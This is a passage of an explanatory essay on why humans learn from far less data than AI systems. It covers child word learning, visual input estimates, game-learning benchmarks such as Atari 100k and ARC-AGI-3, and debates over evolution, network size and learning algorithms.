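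The 2026 tests provide more direct evidence by comparing the order in which models learn words with the ages at which children learn them. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* reports a weak negative correlation for the organisers' baseline, which tended to learn words earlier if children learn them later. Its own 18-layer entry showed no reliable correlation.

The competition is still useful. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on another entry, points out that BabyLM doesn't require a complete simulation of a child. A researcher can remove a grammatical construction from a model's training text and see whether the model still learns it, which nobody could do with a child.

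### How much a child sees

A common objection to all these word counts is that children learn from much more than words. They see the dog while someone says "dog", and they can chase it and pull its tail. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this point in 2024 with a calculation. He took 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves, 10 bytes per second for each fibre and 16,000 waking hours in the first four years:

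(2 × 10⁶) × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A large training corpus at the time held about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at 2 bytes per token. By this estimate, a four-year-old has taken in more than 50 times as much data as a language model. Tripling the child's figure to estimate the total by age twelve gives a ratio of about 170.

LeCun's figure for each fibre is too high. Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded the signals that guinea-pig retinas sent while watching natural scenes, and measured how much information the spikes carried. Scaled up to the million or so output fibres of a human retina, their results give about 10 million bits per second. That is 10 bits per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's 10 bytes. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second might add only 20% to the total. With 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds in twelve years, a child's visual input is

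10⁶ × 10 × 1.2 × (2 × 10⁸) = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A token of text takes up two bytes on disk, but English is so predictable that it carries only about one bit of information per letter, or 4 bits per token. The largest published training corpora contain about 4 × 10¹³ tokens, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. A child's visual input by the age of twelve therefore contains about 15 times as much information as a frontier text corpus. If we measure the text by disk space instead, the ratio is only about 4.

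Even 15 may be too high, because the calculation treats neighbouring fibres as independent and counts the sight of the same bedroom wall as new data every morning. It also leaves out the images and video that many developers now use to train their models. Still, the child may have more data than the model when it is measured in bits, even though the child has at most a few hundred-thousandths as many words. Anyone who says that people learn from vastly less data therefore has to specify that they mean less language.

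### Learning without sight or hearing

A child's extra sensory data can explain how the child learns from so few words only if that data helps with the learning. Children born blind provide a natural test because they miss a very large part of the sensory data that sighted children get. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, while each auditory nerve has only about 30,000. If people needed visual data to learn from so few words, blind children should need many more words or end up understanding much less.

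Children who are blind but have no other disability grow up with ordinary intelligence and learn to talk at roughly the usual ages, with some delays in particular skills. In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described how a blind girl of about three understood words for seeing. When told to "look up", she raised her hands, while sighted children in blindfolds turned up their faces. She had given "look" a sensible meaning based on her own experience of exploring with her hands. Marina Bedny and colleagues (2019) asked adults to judge how similar verbs such as "peek", "stare" and "sparkle" are in meaning. People blind from birth gave much the same answers as sighted people, although they had learned these distinctions almost entirely from language.

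Children can learn language without sound. Deaf children whose parents sign learn sign language on about the same timetable as hearing children learn speech. Deaf children whose families don't sign, and who can't hear enough speech to learn it, often fall seriously behind in language because they don't get it in a form they can take in.

Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, began to learn words at six, when her teacher spelled them into her hand, and later earned a university degree. However, she could see and hear until she was 19 months old, which makes her case less decisive.

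This evidence rules out the simplest version of the sensory objection, that children need so few words because they take in so much visual data. Other sensory experience may still matter, since blind children touch, hear and move through the world, and can act on an object and find out what happens. Nobody has grown up on text alone, so we can't tell how many words a person would need without such experience.

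### A child's view, on camera

Researchers can also test the sensory objection by giving a model some of what a child sees. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used video from a camera that an Australian boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They took 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking time.

They used contrastive learning, training one network for images and another for words so that a frame and an utterance from the same moment produced similar lists of numbers and mismatched ones produced different lists. The training data didn't label which object a word referred to. They tested the model with a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the boy's surroundings. It picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned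 images, scored 67%.

So simple associations between sights and words are enough to learn the names of some things from a small part of one childhood. The test covered only 22 categories, though, and the model did much worse with unfamiliar pictures of objects on a plain background, choosing correctly about 35% of the time. It was also given transcripts, so it didn't have to pick words out of a stream of sound, as a baby does. Vong and Brenden Lake (2025) later used more than 500 hours of video from three children, with automatic transcripts, and found that models could learn such names from each child's recordings, so the first result wasn't peculiar to one boy.

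Video has done less to close the gap in language as a whole. Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models on text with and without matching images, and found that images rarely helped the models learn word meanings unless there was very little text. Gul and colleagues report that none of the BabyLM entries that used images beat the organisers' baselines. Bria Long and colleagues (2024) collected 493 hours of head-camera video from a larger group of children for the BabyView project. Models trained on it improved with more video, but did worse than models trained on curated datasets, especially at vision.

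These failures may have more to do with the methods than with how much seeing helps in learning language. A model can learn from a recording of a child's experience, but it can't decide where to look next or ask what something is called. With present methods, adding a child's visual experience hasn't enabled models to learn language from as few words as a child does.

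## People and machines learning the same unfamiliar games

Researchers can give a person and a machine the same game and measure how much each has to play before doing well. The learner also decides what to try next, which a model trained on recordings of a child's day can't do.

### Hiding what players already know

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible, but didn't tell them the goal. Players took 1.8 minutes on average to finish.

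The researchers then made other versions, most of which differed only in appearance, and had 120 new people play each one. If a change in appearance slowed players down, they must have been relying on whatever it hid.

| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 minutes | – |
| Screen turned on its side, so that things fall sideways | About 3 minutes | – |
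| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for the dangers | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Textured background, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
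| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues masked together | 20 minutes | 40 |

When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door, whereas nearly everyone did in the original game. Players lost even more time when decoys hid which blocks were objects. People normally treat anything that stands out from the background as worth visiting, and in this game that habit helped them more than knowing that keys open doors.

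With all the visual cues masked, players moved around almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing, so the 20-minute average probably understates how hard this version was.

These players could still rely on some assumptions. The character fell downwards, and the left arrow moved it left. They also knew that games have goals, and that moving up or to the right usually means progress. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard themselves, although they had designed it and played an earlier version hundreds of times.

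For comparison, the researchers tested a program that used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to get more reward. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for such programs. Hiding the objects' meanings, the objects themselves or the look of the platforms didn't significantly affect the program's performance. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because of the bias built into its convolutional network, so even this program started with some assumptions.

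On the small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Removing the familiar pictures therefore reduced people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The remaining advantage could come from assumptions the players still had or from a better way of learning, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

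Prior assumptions can also hurt people's performance. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues put a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k test lets a program take 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games. Each action lasts for four frames, and the games run at 60 frames per second:

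100,000 × 4 / 60 ≈ 6,700 seconds, or just under two hours

Researchers convert the points into a score that is comparable across games:

score = (program's points − random player's points) / (human's points − random player's points)

A program that does no better than random play scores 0, and one that matches the human scores 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes that the human results come from a professional player. The player had practised each game for about two hours, and Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the results in 2015. The person and the program therefore get similar amounts of play, although the person also has a lifetime of other experience.

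*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. One part of the program turns the screen into a compact list of numbers, called the state. Another predicts the next state and the reward after a given action. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates how many points will follow from a state.

To choose a move, the program uses its model to predict what would follow from each of several candidate actions, and devotes more of its search to those that look best. It then makes the best move it has found and trains the part that suggests actions to match the search results, so that later searches start from better suggestions. It also compares the state it predicted with the state it computes from the real screen, and corrects the model.

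This lets the program practise without playing. It can also use its current model to re-evaluate situations from earlier in its training, instead of relying on how well a weaker version played them. An inaccurate model would make those evaluations misleading, so early in training the program relies more on the rewards it actually received.

EfficientZero V2 had an average score of 2.43 across the 26 games and a median of 1.29. The average is much higher because of a few games, such as Breakout, where the program scored nearly 14 times the human level. It beat the professional in 15 games but lost in Alien, Amidar, Battle Zone, Chopper Command, Freeway, Frostbite, Hero, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and Seaquest.

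Some of these losses were very large. In Private Eye, a detective game that requires a long search for clues, the professional scored 69,571 points and the program about 100. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the program scored zero. A player earns a point only by getting all the way across, so a program that hasn't yet done this has no reward to learn from.

Progress on this test since 2024 has been modest. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the best method, and its own program averaged 1.34. *NASDAQ* (2026), which also presents a new method, reports an average of 0.93.

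Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged the estimates of five copies of a program called BBF. This raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computing. They averaged only the middle half of the results, which leaves out exceptional games like Breakout, so we can't compare their scores directly with EfficientZero V2's 2.43. They also point out that the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory, so the test leaves out some of the games that are hardest for machines.

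After two hours of play, a program that starts with almost no knowledge can match a professional on a typical game from this set. But a person can usually play such games competently after a few minutes.

### Giving a program human-like assumptions

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a program designed to match people in those first few minutes. It has built-in assumptions like those of human players. These are that a game consists of objects of different kinds, that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that objects affect each other only when they touch. Some objects may chase or avoid others. A player wins or loses when no objects of a certain kind are left, for example when all the butterflies have been caught.

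EMPA has to work out which rules of this type apply. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules, and the program ranks them with Bayes' rule:

probability of the rules, given what happened ∝ probability of what happened, given the rules × prior probability of the rules

Tsividis and colleagues gave every set of rules the same prior probability, so the human-like knowledge is in their choice of which rules the program can consider.

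EMPA then plans moves by simulating the game under the most probable rules. If it hasn't yet seen two objects touch, it makes them touch to learn what happens. If a red block kills the player once, EMPA assumes all red blocks are deadly and avoids them. Double DQN, a standard reinforcement learning program, typically ran into deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them.

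The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, which were simpler than Atari's but often required more exploration. Everyone saw plain coloured blocks, so people couldn't recognise a key or a door. The measure of learning was

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who finishes four of five levels in 800 steps scores 0.8 × 4/800 = 0.004. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human average on 79 of the 90 games, and it was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of them. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, partly because people usually finish within 1,000 steps, when such a program is still moving at random.

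EMPA had two advantages that limit what we can conclude. It received a list of the objects and their positions, while people had to find them on the screen. The researchers also wrote its possible rules in the same language the games' designers used, so the true rules were nearly always among those it could consider. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well this approach would work in environments that don't fit its assumptions. They also leave open whether a machine could acquire such assumptions from experience alone.

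### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, designs tests of how efficiently AI systems learn new skills. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The paper describes a set of original games in which the player is told only to win. The games appear on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

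The designers left out words, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games could rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist and can collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, and that some things pursue goals. Each game had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. Official scores come from games that the foundation doesn't publish.

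Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that each game had at least two solvers, and a typical person might not solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, including those spent finding out how the game works. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it:

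level score = (human actions / AI's actions)²

An AI that beats the baseline gets a small bonus. One that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%.

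In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% under another set, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### One model, two scores

Astra's two scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes the game's screens to a model and carries out its moves. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It lets the model keep written notes from one move to the next, but the model has to choose what to write down. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them.

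Astra's weaker result with the standard harness seems to come mostly from losing track of what it had worked out. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score with the standard harness at the highest setting. People don't have to write notes to remember their last few moves, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions people played under. The standard harness is better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the standard harness. With both models on the standard harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

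At the highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On OpenAI's launch page, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the test. Scores under those conditions are now so close to 100% that these games can't measure much further improvement.

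### Learning fast after a great deal of training

Astra needed less experience than the human baseline to learn these games, which contradicts the general claim that AI needs far more experience than a person to learn something new. But this comparison counts only experience within the games, and leaves out all the text on which OpenAI had already trained Astra. If sample efficiency is measured over a learner's whole existence instead, the comparison still strongly favours people, at least when experience is counted in words.

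Both learners came to the games with some preparation. The adults in the foundation's tests had spent decades handling objects, and many had surely played video games. EfficientZero V2 comes closer to starting from nothing, and it still struggles when rewards are rare. Evolution, childhood experience and a better learning algorithm are all candidate explanations for people's preparation, but that is a separate dispute.

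Astra may also have had more specific preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate huge numbers of similar games and train a model on them, leaving it less to learn during the test. The foundation thinks something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model matched numbers to the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the colour code. The unpublished games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones to make such preparation harder, but outsiders can't easily rule it out for Astra.

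Still, Astra's notes suggest that it did more than recall answers. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. This shorthand resembles the models EMPA builds, but nobody had given Astra EMPA's fixed list of possible rules. Large-scale training may therefore be one way for a machine to acquire useful assumptions about objects and goals. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that models each game by writing a program. The agent was tested on the 25 public games, which the foundation excludes from its official scores because developers can prepare for them.

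Astra's learning differs from a person's in two other important ways. The score counts actions in the game but not the reasoning between them, so a model can do a great deal of computation before each move, while the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Astra also keeps what it learns during a game in its notes and preserved reasoning, whereas a person who has learned a game can come back to it the next week without notes.

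Astra's play also cost much more. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The foundation estimated that electricity equal to the energy used by a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Comparing that with OpenAI's price isn't a fair comparison of energy use, because the price also covers things like chips and staff.

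### Do the games suit human eyes?

The ARC games favour human habits by design. Players see coloured shapes that stand out from the background. Of the single changes that Dubey and colleagues tested, removing this advantage slowed people the most. The foundation also discarded games that too few people could solve. Games based on patterns that people don't notice could produce a very different human baseline.

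This matters most for interpreting the low scores of early 2026. A model might have done badly because of how it handled pictures rather than how well it could learn, but the foundation argues against this explanation. In one version of a game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness built by researchers at Duke University, so it could evidently read the screens. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. These results show that the format didn't make the games impossible, but they don't show that it suited the model as well as it suited people.

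Research on the earlier ARC puzzles gives some support to the idea that vision matters. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats the puzzles as images. Its method solved some very difficult puzzles but failed on some that people find simple, so processing a puzzle as an image isn't enough to give a machine human visual habits.

The games were chosen partly because people could solve them. This bias towards people makes it more impressive that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline, but it also limits how far we can generalise from the result. The games have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is often untrue outside a game. The foundation says the test doesn't represent the complexity of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

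## Why people need less data: evolution, brain size or a better learning algorithm

In June 2026 Dwarkesh published an essay, originally titled *The sample efficiency black hole*, on why AI systems need so much more data than people do. He doubts that developers have made models much better at learning from less data, and thinks models have improved mainly because they were trained on more and better data. He concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", so making today's models bigger wouldn't let them learn as efficiently as a person.

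Samuel Knoche had already argued nearly the opposite in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, such as between an adult with decades of experience and a network that starts from nothing. He expects developers to close most of the rest with methods they already roughly understand. Readers soon countered with Dwarkesh's arguments.

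Both accept that models read far more words than people, but they disagree about why people need fewer. In *More learning, less data*, the computer scientist Albert Gu, like Flapping Airplanes, treats human learning as proof that a more data-efficient design exists, but this proof doesn't show engineers what to copy. If evolution gave people most of their advantage, engineers would have to find a substitute for it. If the brain's size is the reason, they would need larger and more expensive networks. A better learning algorithm might let them reduce data, network size and cost.

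### What fits in a genome

A common explanation is that evolution did a person's pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. On this view a newborn is already a partly trained system, so it is unfair to count only the words a person hears after birth. Dwarkesh replies that the genome is too small to store the results of such training. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, which allows one byte for each of its roughly 3 billion letters. But a letter of DNA is one of only four, so it takes just 2 bits:

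(3 × 10⁹ letters) × 2 / 8 = 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, or 750 megabytes

The smaller figure helps his argument, since the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the genome with the brain's wiring in 2019. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of which neuron each synapse connects to would need

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

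That is about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the list wouldn't even include how strong each synapse is.

Zador thought that babies are born with some abilities, as other animals are. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. He argued that the genome contains rules for wiring, such as which types of cell should connect to which, and that a developing brain can apply one rule millions of times. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tried a similar idea in artificial networks, using a small network to generate the connections of a much larger one. This compressed the larger network by orders of magnitude. Some of the large networks came close to the performance of fully trained networks before any training of their own.

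The size of the genome therefore rules out only babies inheriting a store of detailed knowledge. They could still inherit a brain whose wiring makes certain things quick to learn, and 750 megabytes leaves plenty of room for that. Knoche thinks a few hundred lines of code, far less than one megabyte, might be enough to train an AGI. Nobody knows how much of the genome affects the brain's wiring. Only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, but other parts control when and where cells use those proteins.

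Knoche describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on cellular automata before training it on text. Cellular automata are grids of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. Each sequence followed a different rule, which the model had to work out from the sequence itself. After 160 million tokens of this, the model learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch, and it did better than one that had started with ten times as much web text. It had learned a useful prior for language from data that contained no language and that a short program can generate in full. But a speedup of this size explains very little of a data gap of 50,000-fold or more.

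### Innate rewards

Dwarkesh thinks evolution mattered, though he doesn't compare it to pretraining. He suggests that it found good settings for the brain's learning, including its loss functions. A loss function measures how badly a learner is doing, and the learner changes to reduce it. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist whom Dwarkesh had interviewed, argued that the loss functions were evolution's more important discovery. In pretraining, a language model has one simple objective, predicting the next token, while a baby has many, such as avoiding pain and hunger, seeking out faces and voices, and looking for things it hasn't seen before. Such drives might take little space in the genome and still steer a child towards the experiences that teach the most.

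Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, made the related suggestion that emotions may contribute to what AI researchers call a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. In Dwarkesh's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. A chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong without having to finish the game. Many reinforcement learning methods for language models instead wait until the model has produced a complete answer, which may take thousands of steps, and then give every step the same score.

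Sutskever doesn't think this explains the whole gap. He said that anything developers can do with a value function, they could also do without one, only more slowly.

Knoche's evidence for innate rewards comes from Atari games. DeepMind's Agent57, which got extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, was the first program to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of a well-known set. This curiosity helped it find rewards in games where points are rare. However, it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or more than 40 years of play at normal speed, to pass the human score in the last game, so its success is little evidence that curiosity makes learning faster. According to Knoche, even Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's innate drives, doubts that they explain much of why people need less data than AI.

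### Skills too new for evolution

Sutskever thinks evolution explains some abilities much better than others. Our ancestors needed to see, hear and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may inherit very strong priors for these abilities. He remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours may owe a lot to inherited vision.

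He argues that language, mathematics and programming are different because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically. He takes people's ability to learn them reliably as a sign that humans "might have just better machine learning, period".

The argument is stronger for programming than for language, because people have used language for long enough that evolution could have adapted the brain to it. But even in mathematics, people may be reusing older abilities. In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned the brains of professional mathematicians while they judged statements in advanced mathematics. The active areas overlapped with those used for simple arithmetic and recognising numbers, and lay mostly outside the language areas. If advanced mathematics builds on an old sense of number and space, it may benefit from a prior that evolved for another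 purpose.

Sutskever could answer that applying old abilities to algebra is the kind of learning machines lack. The comparison also has to include the years of schooling most people need to learn algebra. His argument makes it unlikely that evolution gave people a separate prior for each modern skill, but they could still have inherited a few very general ones.

### How much data a bigger network would save

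The brain has more synapses than any published model has parameters, and larger networks need less data to reach the same level. The usual way to estimate the saving is a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, in what people call the Chinchilla paper after one of its models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, which here measures how badly it predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not completely predictable. The researchers fitted A, B, α and β to their results.

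A compute-optimal model is one whose developer has divided the available computation between parameters and tokens in the way that gives the lowest loss. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. At the best division, a small swap neither helps nor hurts, which means that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term A/N^α is then β/α times the data term B/D^β, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term vanishes. The data term can then grow to fill the whole amount without raising the loss, so the developer can manage with fewer tokens, D′:

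B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving in data is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5-fold. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the original fit, and their corrected values give a saving of about 7-fold. Dwarkesh rounds the saving to 10 and points out that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient than the models.

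The saving depends on where the developer starts. The next table applies the formula to some other cases.

| Starting model | Change | Data saved, original values | Data saved, corrected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 15 times as many parameters | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Compute-optimal | Unlimited parameters | 8.5-fold | 7-fold |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Unlimited parameters | 55-fold | 170-fold |

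The factor of 15 comes from Knoche, who compares about 150 trillion synapses in the brain with the 10 trillion parameters that people have guessed for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The model in the last row is like the small ones that developers train on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model would gain much more from being larger, but even 170-fold is far less than 50,000-fold.

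The formula also predicts that a network with unlimited parameters, trained on 100 million words, as many as a child hears, would only match the loss of a compute-optimal model trained on about 1.1 billion tokens. That model would have about 50 million parameters, less than half as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

### Can the formula speak for brains?

Gwern, who writes about AI, objected to this use of the formula in the LessWrong discussion *Scaling hypothesis 2: are humans just more over-parameterized?*. He said that Hoffmann and colleagues were looking for how to train a model with the least compute, not the least data. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, all of the same general design, and didn't make repeated passes through the text. Other methods might follow a different curve. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found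 that LSTMs, an older kind of language network, improved less with size than transformers, the kind used today. Predictions based on the LSTM curve would therefore have badly underestimated transformers.

Gwern is right that the calculation can't set a limit for every possible network. Applying it to the brain also means extrapolating to more than 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. However, the formula gives good support to the narrower claim, which is all Dwarkesh needs, that developers can't match people by enlarging today's models and training them in today's way.

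The Chinchilla formula also suits people poorly because it predicts loss on next-token prediction, a task people are bad at. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people on it in 2022 and found them worse than even fairly small language models. We can't place a person on the Chinchilla curve by measuring their loss, because someone who predicts the next token worse than a model may still understand the text far better. The human advantage must therefore be in something the loss measures poorly, and we can't tell from the formula how much a larger network would help with that.

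Gwern's explanation relies on size in a different way. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he proposes that the brain is an enormous network that learns in large steps from a small and varied set of experiences. It remembers few details but finds general rules, while language models do the reverse. He suggests training a model with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, at a high learning rate, to see whether it copes better with arithmetic and with images designed to fool networks. He calls the idea "unlikely", and nobody has published such a test at that scale.

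Comparisons between species give the size explanation mixed support. Gwern stresses that the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain and that researchers have found no major new mechanism in it, which makes a uniquely human algorithm less likely. But humans and chimpanzees could share an algorithm that machines lack. A raven has only about 2 billion neurons, yet it plans and solves problems about as well as some apes, so how a brain is organised must matter as well as its size.

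Knoche thinks self-driving cars need so much data mainly because their networks are small. The network that steers a Tesla has to fit on the car's computer, which in the version he discusses has 16 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, that is room for at most 32 billion parameters, several thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses. Tesla and Waymo already train their systems in simulated worlds, so he doesn't think a lack of simulation explains their need for billions of miles. His explanation is plausible, although a driver doesn't use the whole brain to steer, and nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth.

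Some experiments on games support the idea that larger networks can learn from less experience. In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues enlarged the network that an Atari-playing program uses to estimate future points. The program exceeded the average human score after two hours of play. The researchers also had to change other parts of the program, because enlarging the network alone usually makes such programs unstable.

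### Getting more out of each experience

Knoche thinks the brain's learning algorithm has an advantage, and that AI researchers already know roughly what it is. People seem to build a model of the world and use it to imagine what would happen if they acted differently, so they can learn without trying everything. Developers do little of this with language models, and instead have them attempt real tasks and reward them for success.

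His main example, besides the Atari programs that plan with a learned model, is a series of programs called Dreamer. Danijar Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,500 hours of recorded play of the video game Minecraft. The program learned to predict the game's pictures, then practised inside its own predictions instead of in the real game. It was the first program to learn from recordings alone how to obtain diamonds, which takes a long chain of steps. An earlier OpenAI program used about a hundred times as much video and did worse. Dreamer 4 still found a diamond in fewer than 1% of its attempts, and 2,500 hours is far more than a person needs.

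Programs can also go over the same experience repeatedly. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* (2023) updated its programs about ten times as often as usual for each action in the game. Normally, a program updated this often fits its early experience too closely to learn well from later experience. To counter this, the paper reset some or all of each program's parameters from time to time and let it relearn from its stored experience. Scores improved significantly, but the method required much more computation.

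Brains do something similar. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while the rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. Byrnes doubts that this makes up much of the difference. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which played some 40 million games against itself. Even if a later program needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important to understanding how such systems learn. He adds that people replaying a memory or playing chess in their heads aren't paying attention to the outside world, so their replay partly replaces sensory data instead of adding to it.

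A rough calculation suggests that replay during sleep adds too little practice to explain the gap. Researchers have found that replay can run about 20 times faster than the original experience. At that speed, eight hours of replay a night would add 160 hours of practice, ten times the 16 hours spent awake. This assumes one replay at a time, and different parts of the brain might work in parallel. But replay would have to be thousands of times more extensive to account for the whole gap in words.

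Another possibility is that the brain has a better way of adjusting its connections than backpropagation, the method AI developers use. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that a brain could plausibly follow, but Knoche and Gwern both observe that none clearly beats backpropagation on artificial networks. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, wondered in 2023 whether it might be the better algorithm. He said GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as the brain. But he was talking about how much knowledge a network can store in each connection, and a method could store knowledge very efficiently and still need enormous amounts of text to learn it.

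### Little text and plenty of computation

Until recently, developers had little reason to use data sparingly, because more text was easy to get and computing power was the main expense. Some researchers now study how to train models when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training a model on the same text up to four times helps almost as much as training on new text. After that, each repetition helps less.

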